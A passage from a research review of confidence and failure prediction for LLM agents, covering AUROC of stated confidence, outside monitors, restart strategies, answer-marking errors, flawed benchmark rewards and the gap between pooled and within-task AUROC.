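Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the table doesn't prove that switching causes the late rise, because the later measurement is also nearer the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. To separate these effects, researchers could compare runs with and without a switch at the same distance from the end, or prevent some agents from switching.

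The results on Humanity's Last Exam also suggest that switches don't fully explain the effect. Most runs there had no detected switch, yet early confidence was still a weak predictor of failure. This evidence is tentative because the longer runs in the timing analysis may have had more switches than average. Part of the reason may simply be that an agent has little to be confident or doubtful about until it finds a candidate answer.

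### Where early warning works better

Early confidence was more useful in coding. Li and colleagues ran three of the same models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and measured the AUROC of stated confidence:

| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Coding, halfway | Coding, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
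| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |

For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the coding AUROC was already 0.760 after a fifth of the run. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so a coding agent can't drop an approach as freely as a searching agent can. Consistent with this, switches were detected in 50.0% of coding runs, compared with 86.8% of BrowseComp runs. But this evidence compares two averages, and the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

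A second model monitoring the run can also give earlier warning than the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 check GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, only up to a given point, for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. They did not give it the correct answer.

| Share of run completed | Outside monitor | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 |
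| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 |

An operator could therefore use the monitor during the run and the agent's own confidence at the end. This was a small demonstration with one pair of models on one benchmark, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.680 would still produce many false alarms. But it shows that the first half of a run contains information about the outcome that the agent's stated confidence does not reflect.

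In household tasks too, an agent's behaviour may predict failure better than its confidence does. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes a pilot on 2,420 ALFWorld runs that used only the sequence of actions and their results. It detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.879 at its best setting, while a simpler frequency-based method got 0.860. The pilot used whole runs, so it does not show how early the signs appear. Mao proposes to look next for patterns in confidence during the run, such as a sharp drop during a particular type of action. In one illustrative failed run, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61 and recovered at the next step, so the average was still 0.88. Mao has not yet tested on agents whether such drops predict failure in general.

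### Interrupting or restarting

Whether these AUROCs are good enough depends on what the operator does with the score. Li and colleagues calculated how well a simple threshold on stated confidence would detect failures, halfway through the run and at the end. Their average precision and recall imply roughly the following for 100 runs, of which 62 fail:

| When | Flag if confidence is below | Failures flagged (of 62) | Successes flagged (of 38) |
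|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 | 33 |
| End | 80% | 29 | 2 |
| End | 90% | 47 | 6 |

Halfway through the runs, a 90% threshold flags almost all of them, and an 80% threshold interrupts nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. At the end, a 90% threshold catches three quarters of the failures with few false alarms.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. Agentic UQ made the agent reconsider during the run whenever its confidence fell below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%, up to ten runs in total. On each restart, the agent was told that its previous answer was probably wrong. To make the comparison fair, they counted all steps, including reflection and restarts.

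Restarting was more accurate for a similar number of steps in all six comparisons, which covered two models on three benchmarks. Its accuracy also rose steadily as Li and colleagues raised the maximum number of runs from one to ten.

This supports restarting for web research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. BrowseConf-Neg restarts the agent with a hint about which answer to avoid, and either the restart or the hint could help even if the confidence scores were uninformative. A comparison with random restarts, using the same number of steps, would show how much the scores contribute. The threshold may also have disadvantaged Agentic UQ, since Zhang, Choubey and colleagues found the best balance at about 90% in their own tests.

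The result also depends on being able to restart the run. This works for web searches, which leave nothing to undo, but not for an airline agent that has already cancelled the wrong ticket.

### Research questions and airline tasks

Stated confidence is much less reliable on airline tasks, even after the run. Its AUROC was between 0.400 and 0.703 in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, compared with an average of 0.85 on research questions in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies had no model in common. Li and colleagues' agents also stated their confidence as they worked, while Bouchard and Chauhan's models assessed a transcript, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of task alone.

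Comparisons within each study give better evidence that the task matters. With the same five models and prompt, "True" or "False" self-assessment did much better on BFCL than on airline tasks. The task also matters when an outside judge scores the runs. Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.82 on retail runs but only 0.64 on airline runs by the same four models. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

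AUROC also depends on how researchers combine the confidence scores from each step. Oh and colleagues averaged stated confidence over the run and got an AUROC of 0.523 for Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks. For the related model Kimi K2.6 on research questions, Li and colleagues' results give about 0.72 with the same kind of average and 0.80 with only the last step's confidence. So averaging probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, but not most of it.

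It is still unclear why airline tasks are harder to assess. One possibility is that the agent can check its answer to a research question against the clues. Once it has found Bartels, it can compare him with each clue, and a good match is strong evidence that the answer is right. An airline agent has no such list and must apply a long policy correctly. If it has misread a rule, it will probably misread it again when it assesses its own work. The database won't necessarily reveal the mistake, because it may accept a change that the policy forbids.

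Refusals could make this worse. In one of Oh, Li and colleagues' airline examples, the agent correctly refuses to cancel a reservation because the policy doesn't allow it. The transcript may look like a failure because the customer doesn't get what they asked for, whereas wrongly cancelling the reservation would satisfy the customer and look like a success. Enough cases like this would push AUROC below 0.5, as happened with self-assessment for three of the five models. Researchers could test this by separating the airline tasks where the agent should refuse from those where it should do what the customer asks. If refusals are the problem, self-assessment should work much better on the second group.

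## How much does the result depend on how answers are marked correct?

To compute AUROC, each answer must be marked right or wrong, usually by a program or another model, and marking mistakes can change the result a great deal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a case where perplexity, a score based on average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 under one marking method and 0.584 under another, with the same model and questions. Most of the evidence comes from short questions, but agent benchmarks also have marking errors.

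### Ways to mark an answer

Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon, and the reference answer is "Neil Armstrong". A cheap way to mark a response is to count the words it shares with the reference. ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to evaluate summaries, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $k$ words, the response $n$ and the reference $r$, the usual version of the score is

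$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n + r}.$$

AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, so researchers also choose a cut-off score, often 0.3 or 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, the wrong answer "Louis Armstrong" passes with a score of $2/4 = 0.5$, while the correct answer "The first person who walked on the Moon was the astronaut Neil Armstrong" fails with $4/15 = 0.27$. No cut-off marks both correctly, because the wrong answer has the higher score.

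Embedding methods compare the meaning of two texts instead of their words. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is how similar the two lists are. This handles synonyms better than word matching, but it still needs a cut-off score for marking an answer correct, and two texts can be close in meaning without naming the same person.

A model judge reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the reference answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), for example, the judge only compares the two answers. Human annotators often do the same job. Santilli and colleagues told theirs to ignore what they knew and decide only whether the two answers were equivalent. A faulty reference would therefore lead both human and model judges to mark answers incorrectly.

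For agents that change records, a program can compare the final state of the database with the expected one, as in τ-bench. The agent's wording then matters much less, but the expected state has to be right.

Human marking is rare. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automated marking. Only 14 of those 61 checked the marks against human ones. Model judges were the most common method (39% of papers), followed by word overlap (28%).

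### Random errors

Some marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues derive how these errors affect AUROC by considering pairs that contain one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong.

- With probability $ab$, both marks are correct, and the score ranks the pair as well as it really can.
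- With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, both marks are wrong, so the pair counts the wrong way round.
- Otherwise the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the score ranks them no better than a coin flip.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

If half the answers are right and 10% of the marks are flipped at random, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.74$. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) obtain the same figure from a formula for balanced classes in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. The flips shrink the distance between every estimator's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, so the estimators' order stays the same on average. The gaps between estimators also shrink, which makes a real difference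 harder to detect in a small sample.

Marking errors distort AUROC much more when failures are rare. Suppose 90% of answers are right and the marker again flips 10% of the labels at random. Of every 100 answers, it marks 18 as wrong, but nine of those are actually right. So $b$ is only 0.5, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

Researchers can correct for random marking errors if they know how often they occur. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample that people have also marked to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones, and marks 62% of all answers as right, the true share of right answers is 60%, because $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.62$. The paper corrects success rates, but the same figures can be used in the AUROC formula.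 In this example, $a$ is 0.87 and $b$ is 0.84, so a measured AUROC of 0.70 implies a true one of about 0.78. The AUROC correction works only if the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score.

### Errors that share a cause with the score

Marking errors are often related to the uncertainty scores, and answer length is the best-documented reason. The probability of a whole sequence falls with every extra token. If each word in the Moon example has a probability of 0.9, "Neil Armstrong" gets $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the 13-word sentence gets $0.9^{13} = 0.25$. ROUGE-L also gives the long sentence a lower score, so the low confidence appears to have predicted an error even though the answer is right.

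This can make a useless score look excellent. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 60% of each group are right. The marker handles the short answers perfectly but fails every long one. It therefore marks 30 answers as right, all of them short, and 70 as wrong, of which 50 are long. Compare two confidence scores:

| Confidence score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for short answers, otherwise uninformative | 0.50 | 0.86 |
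| Informative and unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The length score ranks each answer marked right above all 50 long answers and ties it with the 20 short wrong ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is $(50 + 10)/70 = 0.86$. The informative score has a lower AUROC because 30 of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and it does not systematically rank those low. More data would not help, since the order of the two methods is wrong on average.

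Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect by changing only the marking method. They compared seven methods across four question-answering datasets, four models with about 7 billion parameters and eight uncertainty estimators. The ranking of the estimators depended on the marking method. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, performed well compared with the other estimators under most word-overlap and embedding methods, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

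Four people marked each of 450 answers to test how well automatic marking methods agree with human judgment. The model judges agreed best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference and ignores the response's length. That version would wrongly pass "It was Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin", which names two people. Other overlap and embedding methods depended heavily on the cut-off score for a correct answer, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. All 450 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so agreement could differ for a model that writes in another style.

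*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.3, against GPT-4o mini as a judge. These are the AUROCs of four estimators for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

| Estimator | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, goes from last of these four to first. Perplexity's score drops by 27 points, or 31% of the higher value. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. But with Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789 under the judge.

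Length probably explains much of the fall for eRank and Eigenscore, which are computed from the model's internal activations and had correlations above 0.8 with answer length for Mistral. Perplexity's correlation was negative, so its fall must have some other cause as well. In a more direct test, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers. AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four, though the repetition added no facts.

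But length is sometimes a real sign that an answer is wrong. In the same paper, when the prompts included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral under the model judge, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer there, so an estimator that responds to length may be detecting something useful, though it may not add much to a word count.

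### Choosing a convenient marker

If rankings depend on the marker, a researcher can improve a favoured estimator's ranking by choosing the right one. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far this could go. As a reference, they averaged results over several model judges, and counted how often each estimator came in the top three across their question-answering tests. They then chose the marking method and settings that suited each estimator best:

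| Estimator | In top three, reference | In top three, best marker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 18.8% |

This was a deliberate attempt to cheat, and it doesn't show that anyone has done so in practice. But a researcher could get the same benefit innocently by keeping whichever standard marking method gave sensible-looking results.

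Some of the disagreement between markers comes from software. ROUGE-2 and BLEU both measure overlap in word sequences. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations of ROUGE-2 return zero if either text has fewer than two words, and common implementations of BLEU return zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in their datasets had only one or two words, so these versions of BLEU give the answer "Paris" a zero even when the reference answer is also "Paris".

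Their main remedy is to compute AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it only slightly further. All the judging for the study cost about $40 in model calls. Averaging reduces the effect of errors specific to individual judges, but it doesn't correct errors that all of them make.

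They also recommend tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as writing code that has to pass tests or text that has to meet formal constraints. On the constrained-text tasks, most model judges ranked the estimators differently from the exact check, and only the largest judges with an adapted prompt came close. Another proposal avoids marking altogether by testing whether uncertainty rises when a question is unanswerable or the words of the text have been shuffled, since those labels are known in advance. However, an estimator could react strongly to shuffled text and still miss an ordinary factual error. To combine results from these different tests, they use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and treat each test as a game between two estimators.

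Better markers can't fix faulty reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions that divided their judges most in TriviaQA, a popular trivia dataset, and found obvious faults in most of them. One asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and gave the answer as "(Wild) at". Another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Because these questions were selected for disagreement between judges, they don't show how common such faults are in the dataset.

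### Model judges and their limits

Model judges have the best record of the automated methods on short questions. *The Illusion of Progress* measured agreement with three human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge scored 0.72 and ROUGE-L scored 0.14. The 200 answers were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

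Automated marks that agree closely with human marks can still produce a different ranking of uncertainty estimators. Ilia and Aziz had people mark answers from four models, then compared seven estimators under human and automated marks. Even among automated markers with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 against the human marks, some preserved the order of the estimators much better than others.

The best estimators usually lost the most AUROC when answers were marked automatically instead of by humans. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human marking. Good automated markers (F1 above 0.7) lowered it by 0.11 on average, and mediocre ones by 0.22. Random marking errors would have this effect, since they move an AUROC toward 0.5, and move it more the further away it starts. But they can't explain why bad markers raised the AUROC of the worst estimator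 for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.67 by an average of 0.29. Picking the best and worst of seven estimators on only 100 answers will exaggerate both effects, because the extreme scores are partly due to luck, but this is unlikely to account for changes this large.

Measured AUROC can be too high when the same model supplies the confidence and judges the answers. If the model believes something false, it may state the falsehood with high confidence and then accept it when judging. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. It has the same high confidence in 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and the same low confidence in the rest, so its true AUROC is 0.63. Now suppose a judge wrongly accepts ten of the 40 wrong answers but makes no other mistakes, so it is 90% accurate. If five of those ten answers have high confidence and five have low, the measured AUROC is 0.61. If all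 ten have high confidence, it is 0.73.

Santilli and colleagues warn of this but expect the effect to be limited, because judges make relatively few errors. In Ilia and Aziz's plots, when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own trivia answers, the wrong answers it accepted tended to have high token probabilities. This is only suggestive evidence of the effect, because it comes from a visual reading of one set of 100 answers.

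Giving the judge a reference answer reduces the danger, because its marking then depends less on what it learned in training. Using a different model as judge should also help, although models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses one judge for the training data and another, from a different developer, for the test data. Otherwise, a trained estimator could score higher by learning to predict the judge's mistakes.

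Ilia and Aziz recommend the most direct check, which is to have people mark a sample of answers, compute each estimator's AUROC with the human marks and again with the judge's marks, and see whether the estimators rank in the same order. They found that a fairly small number of human marks was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. The check is still needed when a judge did well in an earlier paper, because the result depends on the task, the model and the estimators being compared.

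### Faulty rewards in agent benchmarks

A database check avoids most problems of wording, but it can still pass an agent that hasn't done the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, slightly more than one running on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces.

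This can penalize a good uncertainty estimator. If an agent gets confused and gives up on such a task, the estimator should give the run low confidence, but the benchmark counts it as a success. If the newer τ²-bench has the same flaw, this may have contributed to the weak results of self-assessment on airline tasks in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests.

Coding benchmarks can also accept faulty code, because their tests don't cover every case or the software that reads the test results has bugs. *UTBoost* (2025) found 79 faulty patches that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, had counted as correct.

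Benchmarks can also mark good work as wrong when the expected result is wrong or the task is impossible. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench. A later version corrected them. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers and new domains, read all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correction before use. Most benchmarks probably don't get such a thorough review.

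Marking successes as failures affects AUROC more as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks, but the benchmark marks five of those successes as failures. Half of the ten recorded failures are then successes, and even a perfect estimator would have an AUROC of about 0.75. If the agent succeeds on 50 tasks and the same fraction of its successes are marked as failures, a perfect estimator would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

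Both figures assume that the errors are random, which is optimistic. If a task's expected result is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly will be marked wrong every time, so repeating the task won't average the error out. The agent's runs will also agree with each other, and it may have good reason to be confident. The wrong labels therefore fall on high-confidence runs, and this lowers the best estimators' scores the most.

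Some agent benchmarks also use model judges. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that GPT-4.1 decides part of the mark on τ²-bench's retail tasks by checking whether the agent's final response meets certain requirements. They advise caution about self-assessment results on these tasks because the agent and the judge may be wrong for the same reasons.

### Failures caused by the simulated user

A run can also fail because the language model playing the customer makes a mistake, such as giving wrong information or contradicting its own instructions. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, counts these errors separately from the agent's. If the simulated customer gives the wrong reservation number, the agent may cancel the wrong ticket without making a mistake itself.

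Whether this failure is a labelling error depends on what the confidence score is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict whether this run will pass, the failure is real and the estimator missed it. But the run is weak evidence of how the agent will do with real customers, so it counts against the estimator unfairly if the score is meant to predict that. The agent has few clues that anything is wrong, so such failures limit the AUROC any method can reach.

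Bouchard and Chauhan used the same simulated user for every agent and set its temperature to 0. This makes comparing the agents fairer, but a simulated user that misreads its instructions can still do so every time. Developers can remove some of these errors when they build the benchmark. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues let reviewers step in when a temporary error by the agent or the user would have ended a test conversation early. For finished runs, researchers could label the user's errors and report AUROC with and without the affected runs. *SEATauBench* labels these errors with a model judge, and such labels would need checking.

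### Missing labels for single steps

Labels for single steps are even scarcer. Few of the benchmarks in Oh and colleagues' survey have them, so researchers usually have to test step scores against the outcome of the whole run. If an agent makes its only mistake at step 15 of 20, the first 14 steps all count as failures, and an estimator that was rightly confident in them will look overconfident.

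Labelling steps by hand takes skilled work. For *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers went through failed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. They first confirmed how each run had failed, then worked backwards to the earliest step that caused it, and recorded evidence and a correction. For instance, an agent might save a file in the wrong folder because it misread a menu ten steps earlier.

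These labels identify the mistake that made a run fail. They don't cover errors that an agent made and corrected in a successful run, so researchers can't use them alone to test whether confidence drops at every error. Researchers would also need to decide what counts as an error when several next steps are reasonable. The correlation between steps that Lin and colleagues measured in household tasks depended heavily on that choice.

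## Can task difficulty or benchmark design alone produce a high AUROC?

A confidence score can have a high AUROC without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on question A and one on question B. Every answer to A has a confidence of 1, and every answer to B has a confidence of 0. AUROC is 0.90 over all twenty answers but 0.50 within each question, because all ten answers to a question have the same confidence.

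The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, computed over attempts at different tasks together. The 0.50 is a within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task. Most published AUROCs for agents are pooled.

### Splitting the pooled figure

Every pair of a success and a failure comes either from one task or from two different tasks. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

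where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task.

In the example, ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. Each question contributes $9 \times 1 = 9$ pairs of its own, so 18 pairs lie within a question, and all of them are ties. Of the other 82, 81 compare a right answer to A with a wrong answer to B, and the score ranks them correctly. The last one compares the only right answer to B with the only wrong answer to A, and the score ranks it wrongly. The formula gives

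$$0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times \frac{81}{82} = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.$$

The share of within-task pairs, $\lambda$, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With $N$ tasks and equally many attempts at each, $\lambda$ is at most $1/N$, which is 2% for the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.01 if the between-task AUROC stayed the same. With one attempt per task, $\lambda$ is zero and the within-task AUROC is undefined.

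Pooled AUROC still reflects what happens in a run, because a score that detects failed attempts also does well when used to compare attempts at different tasks. But a score based on difficulty alone can do equally well. Its AUROC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The table shows the AUROC of a score that ranks many tasks perfectly by difficulty and contains no information about the individual run.

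| Agent's success rate on the tasks | Pooled AUROC from difficulty alone |
|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 0.50 |
| 70% on half, 50% on the other half | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the other half | 0.90 |
| 100% on some, 0% on the rest | 1 |

Agent benchmarks can be near the bottom of this table. In the ALFWorld runs by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 97% of the easiest type of household tasks and 14% of the hardest. On an equal mix of those two types, a score based only on task type would have an AUROC of 0.92.

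### Scores that never use the run

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured the AUROC that difficulty alone produces on real data, using 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. The score used neither the solution's text nor the problem's, and its AUROC was 0.873.

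Papers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut found that none of the papers he compared included a baseline that used only the question. The same difficulty score reached an AUROC of 0.917 on 64 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts at each.

Nobody could use this score on a new task, since it requires the marks of other attempts. It shows what pooled AUROC is possible without any information about the attempt being scored. Within a task, the score ranks failures above successes. If nine of ten attempts are right, each right attempt gets 8/9, because one of the other nine is wrong, while the wrong attempt gets 9/9. The within-task AUROC is then 0, so a fair comparison within tasks uses 0.5 as the baseline instead.

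Agents show the same pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a measure of task difficulty that uses nothing from the current run had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled across tasks, but 0.500 within tasks. Descriptive data about the task, available before the agent starts, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that did use the run had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. On one set of runs, the within-task AUROC was 0.517 after two turns and 0.543 after five, so the agent's first few turns contained very little information about which attempts at a task would succeed.

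### A signal in the first four tokens

Some papers report that a model's activations can predict whether its solution will be right almost as soon as it starts writing. One of these papers, by Joey David (2025), reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Bulut rebuilt this experiment with public solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The data had 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, enough to test whether the same predictor could separate right from wrong attempts at a single problem.

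| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled result after four tokens matches the published one, but within problems the predictor did no better than chance. The pooled AUROC also falls as the model writes more, which would be strange if the activations contained growing evidence about the solution. Bulut's explanation is that the activations still mostly reflect the problem's text after four tokens, and reflect it less as the model continues.

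The pooled column uses eight attempts at every problem, while the within-problem column uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, so the two can't be combined in the formula. Those 22 problems contain 94% of all failures, so the within-problem test covers most of the failures a detector would need to find. At four tokens, the 95% interval for the within-problem average is 0.466 to 0.527, which is consistent with at most a very small average effect.

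A predictor trained on pooled data might miss a signal that exists only within problems, so Bulut also trained a separate predictor for each problem. Three of the 22 problems had a clear signal after four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. The three problems account for 84 of the 2,178 failures. Early warning is therefore possible for some failures, but not for the common ones on hard problems.

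### What the preregistered test can't rule out

Bulut also ran a test whose rules he fixed before seeing the outcomes. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted mathematics problems. The baseline predicted success from the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model was answering. A second predictor added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the solution to these inputs, such as the average entropy of the token probabilities.

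On the held-out problems, AUROC was 0.828 for the baseline and 0.853 with the early measurements added. The gain was 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut had required the whole interval to be above zero, so the test found no detectable benefit.

But the test had only 33 runs, and the interval is too wide to rule out a benefit. A gain of 0.167 would have taken the baseline from 0.83 to almost 1. Bulut had also not decided in advance how small a gain would count as negligible. He rightly gives more weight to the within-problem result, because it uses 5,632 attempts and has a much narrower interval.

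### Confidence over a whole answer

The first few hundred tokens are a hard test because the model has barely begun its answer. Zhou and colleagues instead scored complete answers from five models, which answered AIME 2024 and 2025 competition mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond questions many times each. One score, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most probable and twentieth most probable next tokens, averaged over the answer.

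On average, 99.05% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer came from different questions. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between questions and 0.799 pooled. The pooled figure is almost exactly the between-question one, as the formula predicts. The gap varies by model:

| Model | Within questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.846 |
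| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.684 |

The logit gap would do no better than a random choice at picking the best of several answers by Gemma 4-26B, though someone might choose it for that purpose based on the pooled column. For the same model, negative entropy was worse than chance within questions (0.422) but better than chance when pooled (0.588).

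The between-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero in 47. Part of the advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. These are easy to rank against other questions but have no within-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a different measure, the chance that the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average confidence. That chance was 0.740 over all questions and 0.666 over only those with both right and wrong answers. The average within-question AUROC, weighting every question equally, was 0.615. The remaining difference was no longer statistically clear for the logit gap.

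The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Confidence over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions about as well as confidence over the whole answer. For ranking answers to the same question, short openings were close to chance and the last part of the answer was more useful. Li and colleagues found a similar late rise in web searches, where stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 only at the last step.

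### Detectors that work within questions

Difficulty does not explain every high AUROC. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested three detectors trained on the activations from complete answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the pooled and within-question figures were often close:

| Detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within | TyDiQA, pooled | TyDiQA, within |
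|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

LOTUS, the method Sharma and colleagues propose, reaches a within-question AUROC of 0.881 on TyDiQA, where the model is given a passage containing the answer. That score can't come from recognizing hard questions. Length bias in the labels could explain part of it, since the labels depended partly on word overlap with a reference answer. Still, these results show that an estimator can capture strong information about individual answers, at least on short questions and with labelled training data.

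A trained detector can also benefit from difficulty by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong and recognizing them in the test set. This can happen when researchers split answers at random into training and test sets, because most questions then end up in both. Sharma and colleagues calculate that about 94% of questions do so when each has ten answers and a quarter of all answers are held out. On NQ-Open, HARP had an AUROC of 0.810 when the test questions could overlap with the training questions and 0.677 when they were new. The same would happen to an agent calibrator trained on some runs of a task and tested on others.

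### Mixing easy and hard subsets

Pooling whole datasets causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 90% of runs succeed in the easy half of a benchmark and 10% succeed in the hard half. A score that depends only on which half a task is in has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, even though its AUROC within each half is 0.50. A second score has an AUROC of 0.80 within each half, and its distributions for successes and for failures are the same in both halves, so its pooled AUROC is also 0.80. The first score therefore ranks above the second on pooled AUROC, but below it when the AUROCs of the two halves are averaged.

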